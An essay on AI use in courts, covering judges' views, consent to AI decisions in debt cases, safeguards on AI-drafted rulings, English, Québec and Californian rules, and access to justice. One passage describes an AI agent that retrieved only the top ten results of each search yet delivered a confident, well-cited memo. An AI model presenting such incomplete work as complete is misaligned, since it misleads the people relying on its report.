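Lord Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, argued in his 2023 speech *Oral Hearings in the United Kingdom Courts* that human decision-making in court has a value separate from the decision itself. Legal Futures reported that he wanted litigants to feel that the court had heard their complaints and shown them respect. He did not treat this as decisive, since AI may be more efficient and consistent, and he thought the interesting question was which cases AI should be allowed to decide. More recently, he described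 court-approved AI tools for judges as the "direction of travel" in the UK, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Reed reflects on UKSC Glasgow sitting, changing times and AI*.

Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, is firmer that AI should not replace judges. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* summarises his view that judging needs empathy and moral response as well as logic, and that people will be less willing to accept losing a case if a machine decides it. He would let AI help judges manage large volumes of material, provided courts are open about it.

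Empathy can harm a party who is right but unlikeable if the judge follows it instead of the law, as the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment did. Sumption and Vos make conflicting predictions about acceptance, and neither offers evidence from real litigants.

The arguments of Reed and Sumption are strongest in a contested small claim, where Nowak can explain to a judge when she left the flat. They have little force in a default judgment, because there is no hearing for a machine to replace.

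### Can a debtor consent?

Consent is hardest to obtain in undisputed debt cases, which otherwise look like the easiest to hand to a machine because a human judge already does so little in them. Most county court judgments in England and Wales come by default, so a system that needed both sides to agree could decide very few of these claims.

Treating silence as agreement would not solve the problem. Under Strasbourg case law, a waiver of Article 6 rights must be unequivocal and come with safeguards that match its importance. The GDPR also rules out consent by silence, and according to its preamble, people can seldom consent freely to a public authority because the relationship is so unequal. Defendants who never received the court papers could not have waived those rights.

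Courts already rule against defendants who stay silent, and Article 6 allows this if they had proper notice and can have the judgment set aside. The reason is that defendants could otherwise block a claim by ignoring it, not that they have agreed to who should decide it.

#### Consent in the small print

A creditor could instead obtain a customer's consent before any dispute arises, by adding a clause to its credit agreements or energy contracts.

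The Strasbourg court examined this kind of choice in *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018). Claudia Pechstein, a speed skater, could compete professionally only if she accepted an arbitration clause. The court held that she had not accepted it freely, so the arbitrators had to give her the protections of Article 6. A tenant who needs electricity is in a similar position if every supplier uses the same clause.

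English law goes further for small sums. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitration clause in a consumer contract is automatically unfair for claims of up to £5,000, so it does not bind the consumer. This rule covers private arbitrators, not courts, but it reflects the same worry about people signing away their right to a judge before they know what the dispute will be. Parliament could reasonably extend the rule to AI deciders.

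The AI arbitrator for construction disputes in the United States raises fewer of these problems, because both sides are businesses that choose the procedure. Vos sees no reason in principle to stop competent commercial parties from agreeing to it.

#### Consent after the claim arrives

The fairest time to ask for consent is after the dispute has begun. Suppose Nowak's response pack offered her a choice between a free AI decision today and a trial in about 41 weeks. The supplier, which has many similar claims, would know from experience how often the AI decided in favour of suppliers, but Nowak would not. To be fully informed, she would need to know how often the AI wrongly favours creditors, and how often it wrongly favours debtors, in cases like hers.

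A debtor would have little reason to consent to an AI decision, because refusing usually delays the case and lets her keep the money for longer. An individual claimant, such as a customer who wants a refund for a badly fitted kitchen, would have more reason to consent, but the business would then have an incentive to refuse. A voluntary scheme might therefore attract few contested claims, and a court that needed to save money would be tempted to make the AI decision the standard route, with a right to opt out.

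Estonian payment orders already work this way. The opt-out gives a debtor who reads the papers more protection than a consent form, because refusing is free and needs no explanation. It does not protect someone who never receives them. Lord Sales's alternative, a later human review, has the same weakness, because the debtor has to ask for it and few people with a default judgment against them do.

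#### A signature instead of consent

The conditions that Vos and Sales propose apply only to decisions made by a machine. If a judge signs an AI draft, the law normally treats the decision as the judge's, so the court doesn't need new legislation or anyone's consent. In Los Angeles, the parties may not learn that AI drafted the ruling.

A court under pressure therefore has a reason to keep a judge in the process even if that judge adds almost nothing, because the signature removes the need for consent. If Nowak's judge spends half an hour on her file, she has had a human decision and the court does not need her consent. Her consent is still not required if the judge spends only 30 seconds, even though she has then lost most of what consent was meant to protect.

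## Safeguards that keep the judge decisive

A judge's signature is normally enough to make an AI draft the judge's own decision, so it is up to each court to make sure that the judge has really decided the case. A court can limit what the AI produces, make judges look at the file before they sign, test whether the judges' checks work, and give the parties ways to object. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards with real judges, and most of the safeguards take up some of the time that courts hope to save.

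### Twenty errors in 1,000 drafts

Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 rulings, 5% of them are wrong, and the reviewing judges catch 60% of the wrong ones. These rates are invented for illustration. The judges correct 30 of the 50 wrong drafts and sign the other 20, so 2% of the rulings that take effect are wrong.

If an AI tool gets 50 drafts wrong and judges catch 60% of the errors, 20 survive. Halving the tool's mistakes or raising the judges' catch rate to 80% would reduce that to 10. But a better tool may make judges less careful because they see mistakes less often. If the tool got only 25 drafts wrong but judges caught only 20% of the errors, 20 would still survive.

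Judges can also add errors. If they wrongly changed 1% of the 950 correct drafts, there would be about 30 wrong rulings instead of 20.

### Limits on cases and tasks

A court can bar AI from certain cases or tasks. For example, it might let a tool check uncontested debt claims against a list of legal requirements, but not recommend which of two witnesses to believe. This prevents anchoring and automation bias in the barred tasks, because the judge has no AI recommendation to defer to.

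The High Court of Gujarat in India has one of the strictest policies, which bars AI from composing any ruling, even if a judge reviews the text afterwards, and from sorting or organising evidence, according to Business Standard's *Gujarat HC bars use of AI for decision-making, drafting of judgment*. In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council, whose guidelines cover federally appointed judges, set different limits for different uses. Judges may use AI to build timelines from undisputed facts or to write summaries that they then check, according to Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026). They may use it to look for inconsistencies in the evidence or for the usual range of damages only if they verify the results independently. They may not use it to settle questions of fact or law.

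Strict limits on AI deprive judges of some help. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer quoted in *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire* (Vernier, 2026), argues that restricting AI to neutral summaries wastes its strength in finding inconsistencies. Strict limits can also lead judges and clerks to hide their use of AI. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) points out that a ban may not stop a curious judge or clerk from using a model on a personal device.

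The Los Angeles trial supports choosing tasks by how easily a person can check the result, since the students gained most where checking an answer was quicker than finding it. The size of the claim is a poorer guide. Uncontested debt cases suit AI because the questions have definite answers, but nobody on the other side will read the ruling, so a court that allows AI in these cases needs other safeguards.

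### Safeguards before the judge signs

#### Links to the case file

Citations in the software's recommendations are meant to let the judge quickly check for hallucinations and misread documents. Worledge and colleagues had their tool select and verify quotations before writing its explanation, because earlier research had found that this produces fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and the citations together. Most of the cost is in building the software. Their trial did not test how much the citation links themselves helped.

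A judge cannot tell from links what a tool left out. Ho and Martin asked an AI agent to analyse the public comments on the repeal of some environmental regulations. It worked through about 1,200 pages in 18 minutes and wrote a memo with precise citations. They found only by inspecting the agent's steps that it had retrieved just the top ten results of each search, so it could have missed important objections. A court tool could reduce this risk by also listing the documents it did not use. In Anna Nowak's energy bill case, that list would include her letter to the landlord.

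#### The judge's own view first

To reduce anchoring, the software can hide its recommendation until the judge has recorded a provisional answer, such as "£520, because she left on 31 March". It then shows the recommendation, and if the figures differ, the judge has a reason to look again.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two online experiments on whether people should see AI advice before or after making their own judgment. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements, with advice from a supposed AI system. The advice matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before giving their own judgment.

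The researchers also describe a study in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the computer's assessment, and another after, were more accurate than those who saw the assessment before making any prediction or never saw it. In another study, on choosing healthier meals, deciding before seeing the AI's advice reduced the influence of wrong advice but did not remove it.

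The participants in Agudo and colleagues' experiments were not judges and had no backlog of cases. The researchers cite earlier work in which lay people and professionals behaved alike, but judges and law students have differed sharply in at least one experiment on legal reasoning. Their finding is still the best available evidence for any safeguard against anchoring.

The main drawback is that the judge has to read the file before seeing the draft, so the draft saves only writing time. But a time-stamped record would let an appeal court check the order of work. Colombia's Constitutional Court could do this only because the judge in that case had disclosed his chat. For default judgments, the judge or clerk could answer each item on the checklist before seeing the AI's answer. The Los Angeles trial did not test this because it showed the checklist items and the AI's answers together.

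#### A minimum review time

The software can keep the signature button locked until the judge has had the file open for a set time or has opened every document. This is meant to prevent the mass approval that Vos predicts when a judge is given 1,000 machine-made decisions. The court decides how much time this takes.

A judge can meet a fixed minimum review time by leaving the file open without reading it. The minimum also cancels any time saved by a tool that makes proper checking faster. The Los Angeles trial set a maximum of ten minutes per case, not a minimum, so it offers no direct evidence on either point.

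A limit on the number of drafts per day would be harder to evade. With six hours of review a day, a judge can handle 90 files at four minutes each, or about 25 at 14 minutes. The court would have to choose one of those numbers openly when it set the judge's workload.

#### A second reader

A second person can check the file without seeing the first person's answer. If second readers also caught 60% of errors, the 20 errors that got past the first reader would fall to eight. That rate is optimistic, because the remaining errors are harder to catch and both readers may trust the same misleading summary. If they caught only 30%, 14 would remain.

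Careful people disagree, as the trained assistants in the Los Angeles audit sometimes did. But having a second reader for every draft doubles the review time. A court could save money by using second readers only for a random sample of drafts or for cases involving large sums.

A cheaper safeguard is to make the AI the second reader. The judge decides first, and the AI then looks for facts in the file that the ruling does not address. Worledge and colleagues suggest that people and their tool may make different mistakes and so can correct each other, but their trial did not establish this.

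### Safeguards that test the checking

#### Planted errors

A court can add drafts with deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong sum or a missing letter, to the judges' queue and count how many the judges catch. This is meant to counter fading attention. It also lets the court estimate how often judges catch mistakes, which it cannot learn from ordinary work because it does not know which of those drafts are wrong.

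Reviewing 50 planted drafts for every 1,000 real ones would take the judges about 12 more hours, at 14 minutes per draft. The court would also need a reliable way to withdraw the planted drafts before anyone received one as a ruling.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how well one judge catches errors. A judge who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 39% to 78%. Pooling the results of many judges gives a better estimate for the group and protects judicial independence, since a ministry could use individual scores to put pressure on judges. The Superior Court of Québec protected its volunteers in a similar way by keeping their AI conversations private from the court's leadership and the justice ministry.

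Agudo and colleagues' experiments worked on the same principle, because the researchers knew which advice was wrong. In court, judges may learn to spot the kinds of mistakes testers tend to plant but miss the kinds the tool makes.

#### Random audits

In a random audit, people who did not work on the cases recheck a sample of finished rulings. It is the most valuable safeguard for default judgments because it is aimed at errors that nobody reports. The method worked in the Los Angeles audit, which found defects that the court's own review had missed.

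That audit, which used written instructions and three independent readers per file, is also a useful model for other audits. The readers marked only 11 of 8,400 answers to individual questions "Unclear". At 14.1 minutes per reader per file, checking 188 files took about 132 hours, not counting the work on the instructions. That is 16 seconds for each of the 30,000 requests the court handles in a year.

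If 2% of rulings were wrong, an audit of that size would find about four, too few to compare one tool or group of judges with another. The audit also comes too late to prevent the harm, so a court should reopen every wrong ruling it finds, not merely count it.

#### Logs of changes to the draft

Software can save each draft alongside the final ruling and record what the judge changed. This costs very little and addresses the risk that judges will approve drafts out of habit. The log should separate changes to the outcome or the sum awarded from changes to the wording, because a judge can rewrite every sentence of a draft and still repeat its mistake.

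In Catalonia, officials use a program called RisCanvi to assess how likely prisoners are to reoffend. They disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite this as a sign that the officials complied too readily.

However, a low rate of disagreement does not by itself prove deference. In the invented example, judges who catch most of the errors change only 3% of the drafts, almost the same rate as in Catalonia.

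### What the parties can do

#### Notice

Courts can tell the parties that AI helped with their case, and ideally show them what it produced. This can help catch omissions, because a party is often the only person who knows that something is missing. The errors in the faulty American orders were discovered when the losing side read them closely. Notice costs little if the court adds it to papers it sends anyway, though it may lead to more challenges.

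If the court tells Nowak only that it "may use AI", she has nothing specific to correct. It would do better to send her the AI's summary a week before the hearing, much as the American Arbitration Association's scheme gives parties a summary they can correct. The court should not treat her silence as approval.

#### The right to refuse

A party can also have the right to ask for a judge who works without an AI recommendation or draft. This protects people who object to AI on principle or who think their case is unusual. It adds little work for the court if few people ask.

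The right to refuse an AI draft is worth less if using it means a longer wait. A creditor can wait more easily than a person who needs a refund, so a court should keep cases with and without AI drafts in the same queue. It would also have to ensure that the new judge never sees the draft, since a party's refusal does not remove the draft's influence on a judge who has read it.

#### Fresh review

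In a fresh review, another judge decides the case again without deferring to the first result. This is meant to catch errors that the other safeguards missed. English small claims hearings take about an hour, so if 30 parties in 1,000 asked for a fresh review, the court would need about 30 more hours for hearings, plus preparation time.

Fresh review depends on people asking for it. If the people affected by the 20 surviving errors asked at the same rate as people with default judgments, about 1%, fresh review would correct one error in every 5,000 drafts. People with a wrong judgment probably ask more often, but many will not know that the judgment exists. Fresh review is therefore a good safeguard in contested claims but a weak one in default cases, unless the court itself starts the review after an audit.

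### Retesting after updates

A software update delayed the Québec pilot, and the Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) later recommended tests after every platform update, a fast way for users to report problems, and a formal procedure for suspending a faulty tool. The court advises treating this work as a permanent cost.

Ho and Martin also want the software to record which model and version produced each result, and contracts to require notice of significant model changes, because a court cannot schedule tests for an update it does not know about. Running such a system takes staff. A Stanford platform that gives nearly 40,000 students and employees access to several models needs one or two full-time engineers, plus part-time and contract support.

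The tests must also include enough questions. Québec's court asked each of its tools ten. A tool that gets 10% of questions wrong would answer all ten correctly about a third of the time, so a short test can easily miss a serious decline. The 168 Los Angeles cases with agreed answers are a better model, though a court would have to keep adding new cases as the law changes.

### How much time is left to save

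The time these safeguards require depends on how long it takes to check each file properly. Checking 1,000 default judgment files would take 67 hours at the four minutes per file that Los Angeles research attorneys spend, and 233 hours at the 14 minutes that the auditors spent.

The table compares both figures with an invented baseline of 20 minutes for a judge without AI to read a file and write a ruling. The two minutes for recording a provisional view and the 14 minutes for the second reader are also assumptions.

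| How the court works | Average minutes per case | Hours for 1,000 cases | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the file and writes the ruling without AI | 20 | 333 | None |
| Judge checks an AI draft quickly | 4 | 67 | 267 hours (80%) |
| Judge checks an AI draft carefully | 14 | 233 | 100 hours (30%) |
| Judge also records a view before seeing the draft | 16 | 267 | 67 hours (20%) |
| Court also adds a second reader for one case in ten | 17.4 | 290 | 43 hours (13%) |

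A vendor could truthfully advertise the 80% and a careful court could end up with 13%. The difference comes entirely from the checking.

Default judgments take only four minutes each, so there is much less time to save. Raising that to 14 minutes would add 167 hours per 1,000 cases. Even if AI cut the longer check by a quarter, as it cut the students' time in the Los Angeles trial, the court would need about 173 hours per 1,000 cases, compared with 67 today.

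However, the careful check may not need 14 minutes, since the students who used the tool caught 84% of the defects in just over four minutes. That is a good reason to adopt such a tool, but doing so would not free up staff.

### The English rules

The judiciary of England and Wales has one of the fuller sets of rules, in two documents. Its guidance of October 2025 advises individual judges and their staff. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, sets out how the senior judges, the court service and the justice ministry should introduce AI. It calls the approach "cautious but positive" and says AI will support judicial decisions but not replace them.

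The position statement contains four main controls, as described in Scottish Legal News' *England* and Legal Cheek:

- **Approved tools only.** Judges may use only approved tools for judicial work. The tools must keep data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have web access switched off.
- **Every output verified.** The responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" each AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.
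- **No AI determining outcomes.** AI must not decide a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.
- **One steering group.** A group chaired by the lead judge for AI is the only route for approving and overseeing tools. It examines legal, ethical, security and data protection issues before a product or a new use goes ahead, and staff can bring concerns to it.

The October 2025 guidance requires judges to read the underlying documents and to check any information from an AI tool before relying on it. They should also ask clerks and assistants how they use AI, which addresses a gap that American federal judges reported in their own chambers. If a litigant seems to have used a chatbot, the judge may ask what checks the litigant made. Judges generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment.

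These rules are strong on who is responsible and which software is safe, but weaker on proving that a judge verified the AI's output. A judge who skims a draft and one who studies the file can both say they verified it, and the guidance sets no minimum time, audit or log that would distinguish them. The pilots have examined how much human checking AI outputs need, which would show whether a judge with 1,000 drafts can realistically verify every one.

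The ban on AI determining outcomes also leaves room for AI to influence them. The pilots include summaries, timelines and document analysis, and any of these can shape a decision by leaving something out. The main protection is the judges' duty to read the documents, but following it means that a summary saves them little reading. If they neglect that duty, the summary may determine the outcome despite the ban.

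### Québec and California compared

Québec's governance framework of September 2025 covered only the Superior Court's pilot, while the rules in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) apply to every state court that allows generative AI.

| | England and Wales | Québec Superior Court pilot | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Approved tools only | Nine tools that the court configured | Each court chooses, and may ban AI |
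| Draft rulings | AI must not determine outcomes or displace reasoning | Excluded, with refusals built into the software | Allowed unless the court restricts them |
| Checking | Judge verifies every output | User verifies every output | "Reasonable steps" to verify |
| Openness | No general duty on judges to describe preparation | Published framework and evaluation | Judge should consider disclosure |
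| Oversight | One national steering group | Chief justice, with tracking of errors during the pilot | Each court |

Québec's framework went further than the English rules. It built the limits into the software instead of relying on each judge to remember them, and it committed the court to tracking errors and publishing the results. The court did both, which is why so much is known about its pilot.

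Even so, practice differed from the written rules, so a court cannot assume that a safeguard works just because its policy includes it. The Superior Court of Québec stated in its framework that all data would stay in Canada, but it later could not guarantee this. The framework also ruled out summaries of long texts, yet several judges reported summarising documents.

In August 2026, the chief justices of Québec's four main courts signed common guidelines on AI use, which cover the Court of Québec, where small claims are heard. According to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, judges may use AI to correct or translate text they have written, but not to assess evidence, determine an outcome or formulate reasons, and they should not use it when in doubt. The guidelines followed press reports that a Québec judgment had cited nonexistent cases.

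*« Juger est un acte exclusivement humain »* (Vernier, 2026) explains that the guidelines separate "descriptive" from "normative" selection. AI may report who said what and in what order, but may not decide what is relevant or credible. This distinction is as hard to maintain as the European Commission's distinction on timelines, because any summary has to leave out what seems less relevant.

California's rules on checking AI material are weaker for judges deciding cases than for court staff. Rule 10.430, which is binding, requires court policies to make people verify AI material and correct its errors, but it covers only court staff and the work that judges do outside deciding cases. When judges decide cases, a separate standard says only that they "should" take reasonable steps to verify AI material, including anything that others prepared for them. A research attorney who drafts a ruling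 with AI therefore has a firmer duty to check it than the judge who signs it.

Neither California text defines "reasonable steps", so a court with 30,000 files might consider four minutes per file reasonable even if a debtor in one of those cases would not. New York's courts are closer to the English model. They limit judges and staff to approved tools and require AI training for all judges and for other staff with computer access, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*.

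### Figures a court should publish

To show that its judges decide, a court would need to publish more than its policy. The most useful figures, broken down by type of case, are:

- how often judges changed the outcome or the sum in a draft, not counting changes of wording
- the median review time, and the share of rulings that judges signed within a few minutes
- the number of planted errors and the share that judges caught
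- the share of rulings in a random audit that were wrong, and whether the errors favoured the creditor or the debtor
- how many people asked for a fresh review, and how often it changed the result
- the model version in use, with the date and results of its last test

The court should also publish audit figures for comparable cases decided without AI. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a 2% error rate is an improvement.

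These figures can also be checked against one another. Suppose a court reports that judges changed the outcome in 3% of drafts, caught 60% of planted errors and left 2% of rulings wrong. If the changes were all corrections, about 5% of the drafts were wrong and the judges caught three-fifths of those, which matches the 60% they caught among planted errors.

Suppose another court also reports a 60% catch rate on planted errors, but its judges changed only 1% of outcomes and left 4% of rulings wrong. As in the first court, about 5% of the drafts were wrong, but the judges caught only a fifth of those real errors. Either the planted errors were too easy, or the judges were more careful when they suspected a test. If this court published only its catch rate on planted errors, it would look as safe as the first.

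## Whether AI assistance widens access to justice

Checks on AI drafts protect people whose cases reach a judge, but many people never get that far. Some drop a valid claim because a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth, and many others lose a debt case without answering it. AI tools already help some people sue who would otherwise have dropped their claims. Nobody has yet shown that the tools help people who don't answer debt cases, and the tools may make it cheaper for companies to sue those people.

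### Five measures of access

People have access to justice if they can get a legal problem resolved correctly, within a time and at a cost they can bear. Five measures cover most of this definition.

| Measure | What to count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Claims brought | Valid claims that people would otherwise have dropped | Total filings also include weak claims and companies' bulk claims |
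| Time | Weeks from filing to decision | The English figure for small claims leaves out cases that end in mediation |
| Cost | Fees, lost working time and any lawyer's bill, as a share of the sum in dispute | A cheap win is worth little if the loser never pays |
| Participation | Defendants who respond | Some people who don't respond owe the money and have nothing to argue |
| Correct outcomes | Wrong rulings in a random audit, and whom they hurt | Appeals reveal only errors that somebody noticed and could afford to contest |

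Dropped claims are the hardest to count. Many legal problems never reach an adviser or a court and so leave no record, as Sargeant (2026) points out in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust.

Helping more people defend claims can also lengthen waits for a hearing. Between April and June 2026, the county courts of England and Wales gave about 346,000 default judgments. In the same quarter, defendants contested 82,000 claims and the courts held 12,000 trials, according to the Law Gazette, or roughly one trial for every seven defences. If chatbots led 5% of the people who now lose by default to file a defence, the courts would receive about 17,000 more defences a quarter. At the same ratio, that would mean about 2,500 more trials, a fifth more than now. Everyone would wait longer unless the courts found more judges or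 shortened the hearings.

### Why people drop small claims

In a 2016 review of the civil courts in England and Wales, Lord Briggs identified very poor access to justice for small and moderate claims as the system's main weakness. He gave two reasons: lawyers cost too much relative to the value of such claims, and a claimant who loses may also have to pay the other side's lawyers. The small claims procedure reduces the second risk by limiting the legal costs a party can recover, but this also means that winners who hired a lawyer usually have to pay their own lawyer's bill.

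In purely financial terms, a claim is worth bringing if the sum in dispute, multiplied by the chance of winning and actually collecting it, is greater than the cost the claimant will not get back. If a lawyer would charge £3,500 (an invented figure) to recover a £7,000 debt, the claimant needs a better than even chance of collecting. If the cost were £400, a 6% chance would be enough.

Garfield AI, a law firm that Britain's solicitors' regulator authorised in 2025, uses AI to pursue debts of between £30 and £10,000. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, describes its first win at trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, had an unpaid invoice for nearly £7,000. For about £400, the firm's software drafted a formal demand, the court documents and the witness statements, and assembled the papers for trial. A human barrister, Dominic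 Li, argued the case at a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May 2026, and the court ordered payment of the debt. According to Philip Young, one of the firm's founders, Taquidir also had to resist a counterclaim.

Taquidir's case is a plausible example of a claim that AI made affordable, although nobody can know whether Taquidir would otherwise have given up. A success rate can't be estimated from one win. The £400 covered the work before trial, but Robbie gives no figure for the barrister's fee. The hearing also took about three times as long as a typical small claims hearing, so only the claimant made a saving.

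The arithmetic is less favourable for smaller sums. A claimant spending £400 to recover £740 would need a 54% chance of collecting to break even. Garfield may well charge less for a simple claim, but it can't control the chance of collecting, and most judgments on the public register in England and Wales remain unsatisfied.

Young says that businesses write off debts because of the time and stress of a lawsuit as well as the cost. Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026) reports a median wait for a small claims trial of 37.6 weeks in the first quarter of 2026. The median rose to 41 weeks in the second quarter. It is not known how many people this wait deters. There is also little evidence that AI for judges can shorten it, since the trial in Pakistan measured resolved cases and not waiting times.

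### The predicted "tsunami"

Briggs predicts a "tsunami" of claims from people who describe a grievance to a chatbot in no particular order and get back a document good enough to start a lawsuit. Court staff and judges need far longer just to read the document than the seconds the chatbot takes to write it. Sir Geoffrey Vos also predicts a dramatic increase in claims. In February 2026 he said that ChatGPT or Copilot had become litigants' "first port of call", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims*.

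Official figures for England and Wales show a large increase in claims, but not yet the one Briggs describes. The county courts received 1,938,000 claims in 2025, 12% more than in 2024, according to the Ministry of Justice. They received a record 571,250 in April to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier. The ministry believes that claims over parking on private land probably drove the latest increase, Legal Futures reports. Claims for under £500 rose by 21%, to 245,000. Briggs has in mind people with grievances, not parking companies that file thousands of claims, although those companies may use AI too.

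The evidence of a surge is stronger in American federal courts, which hear few ordinary debt claims. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil filings from 2008 to 2025. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards, and an increase remained after adjustment for earlier trends and other factors.

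Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found a similar pattern in more than 4.5 million civil cases, not counting those brought by prisoners. The share was stable at about 11% until 2022, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. It reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, when people without lawyers filed 41,490 cases, nearly double the average before AI, and accounted for 59% of the growth in civil lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. (Law360 Pulse reports that the share itself roughly doubled, but both studies put the increase at about half.)

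The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the rise. But the growth came mainly in cases with formulaic documents, such as consumer credit disputes and foreclosures, which is consistent with that explanation. Shah and Levy expect a bigger effect in state and local courts, which handle more than 90% of American civil cases and usually charge about half the $405 federal filing fee. Filings there also rise for other reasons. Karp (2026), in *Economic Pains Drive Up Financial Civil Cases In State Courts*, attributes a recent rise in financial cases to strained household budgets.

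Some research finds that AI has had little effect on the outcomes of these cases, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. If twice as many people sue and the success rate stays the same, twice as many people win, but the number of unsuccessful claims that defendants have to answer also doubles. Shah and Levy also found that cases without lawyers now contain more motions, so each one takes more of a judge's time.

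#### More claims or more decisions

Vos argues that the extra cases improve access to justice, even if courts will need AI to process them. He also reports that judges find AI-drafted papers from people without lawyers generally better than what such litigants used to file. Briggs agrees that AI could greatly improve access, but only if the courts can decide the extra claims within a reasonable time. The two judges agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether bringing a claim counts as access before a court has resolved it.

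The civil courts of England and Wales used to make an operating surplus of about £100 million a year, which could have paid for more staff, but the surplus disappeared during the pandemic. Briggs expects the backlog in the criminal courts to take priority for public money. He also rules out raising court fees to hold back claims, citing the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling against employment tribunal fees.

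The latest figures partly support Briggs. In April to June 2026, defendants contested 15% more claims than a year earlier, but the courts held 10% fewer trials. This is not yet a collapse, because many contested claims settle and the median wait for a small claims trial was only 0.7 weeks longer than a year before.

### Who gains when the defendant is absent

In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases, and the claimant is often a company that buys old debts. If AI only speeds up these cases, it mainly helps debt buyers collect sooner. Creditors have a right to justice too, and some are freelancers like Taquidir, but a debt buyer that files thousands of claims already has access to the court.

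Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers may use AI to file more cases. Los Angeles court staff review about 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. If requests rose by a quarter and staff hours stayed the same, that time would fall to about 3.2 minutes. Even if the share of judgments that the court should have refused stayed at the 4% found in the audit, the number of those judgments would rise from 1,200 to 1,500 a year.

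A tool that catches defective claims could reverse this, so the number of defects caught matters more than the time saved. If the improvement in the Los Angeles trial, from 75% to 84% of defects caught, holds up in a larger test, debtors would benefit without having to do anything.

Help for defendants could also make the contest more equal. In 41% of the claims that defendants contested in England and Wales in late 2025, only the claimant had a lawyer, while in 3% only the defendant did. Law360 Pulse quotes Zhong, a litigant who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, calling AI "a game changer" for drafting and filing. AI might similarly help Anna Nowak, whose first language is Polish, answer her energy supplier's claim, provided that the court papers reached her.

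There is weak evidence that more defendants are responding. The share of new claims that were contested rose from about 13.9% in April to June 2025 to 14.4% a year later. The change could have many causes, and most claims are still uncontested.

#### People the tools serve badly

AI may also be least helpful to the people who need it most. Sargeant describes a government evaluation of digital court services in England and Wales, which found that Black applicants for probate (the authority to deal with a dead person's estate) were the least likely to apply online, and that people whose disabilities significantly limited them were more likely to use paper.

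In Australia, researchers tested a tool meant to send requests for free legal help to the right team of lawyers. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a tool misses requests of a certain type and when it wrongly assigns other requests to that type. The tool scored 0.67 overall but only 0.54 on requests from older people, and the type of legal problem did not explain the gap. The researchers found the gap only because they scored each group separately. Sargeant found no British study of a justice tool that scored groups separately.

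### What evaluators leave out

Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in use or in development in the British justice system and, in an accompanying policy brief, counted only seven with any public evaluation. Those evaluations mostly report how much time staff think they save, how satisfied they are and how well a tool performs a narrow task. Sargeant found no study of what happened to people in Britain whose cases went through an AI-assisted process.

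Evaluations of AI assistance can easily overlook the public's experience. Caddy, for example, drafts replies for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice. Its developers ran a randomised trial, which is rare in this field, sending each question from an adviser either to Caddy or to a human supervisor. They have published only selected results, which cover the experience of advisers but not of the people seeking advice. Six local offices were using Caddy by January 2026.

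In other words, evaluators could call a tool a success because an adviser answers faster, even if the client misses a deadline. Sargeant does not conclude that the tools are harmful. A faster system is itself a gain in access, and the review leaves open whether AI will help or hurt overall. (Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, credits Sargeant with an analysis of more than 3,800 legal questions put to a chatbot, but that was a Czech study which the review cites.)

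The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, published a report on 5 October 2026 about the court system and "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. According to *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026), a summary by the law firm TLT, the report's main conclusion is that such AI will make a failing system's problems worse rather than fix them. The court service has spent more than £1 billion on digital reform and still handles over eight million paper forms a year. Its online service for money claims can't handle a case with more than one unrepresented defendant and excludes many consumer credit claims.

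These are ordinary failures of administration, and a better language model does not fix them. If Nowak's defence is on paper and the supplier's claim is in a database, a tool that reads only the database will miss his defence. The Law Society also warns that if AI becomes the "front door" to justice, people who cannot use it may be locked out.

### Whether litigants would trust the result

People who distrust a court may not use it, so their opinion of AI affects access too. Joe Tomlinson and colleagues, whose work Sargeant reviews, ran two experiments in Britain. Participants read about a case in a tribunal that mostly hears benefits appeals, and were randomly assigned a description that did or did not include AI.

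| What the AI did | Participants | Agreed that the process ensured fairness, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised the case papers | 1,186 | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Recorded and summarised the hearing | 1,242 | 23.3% | 14.5% |

Trust fell in both experiments, but the two cannot be compared because their trust levels without AI were so different. Many participants saw the AI as a shortcut unworthy of a judge. Summaries are among the mildest uses of AI in court, so a draft ruling might well reduce trust more.

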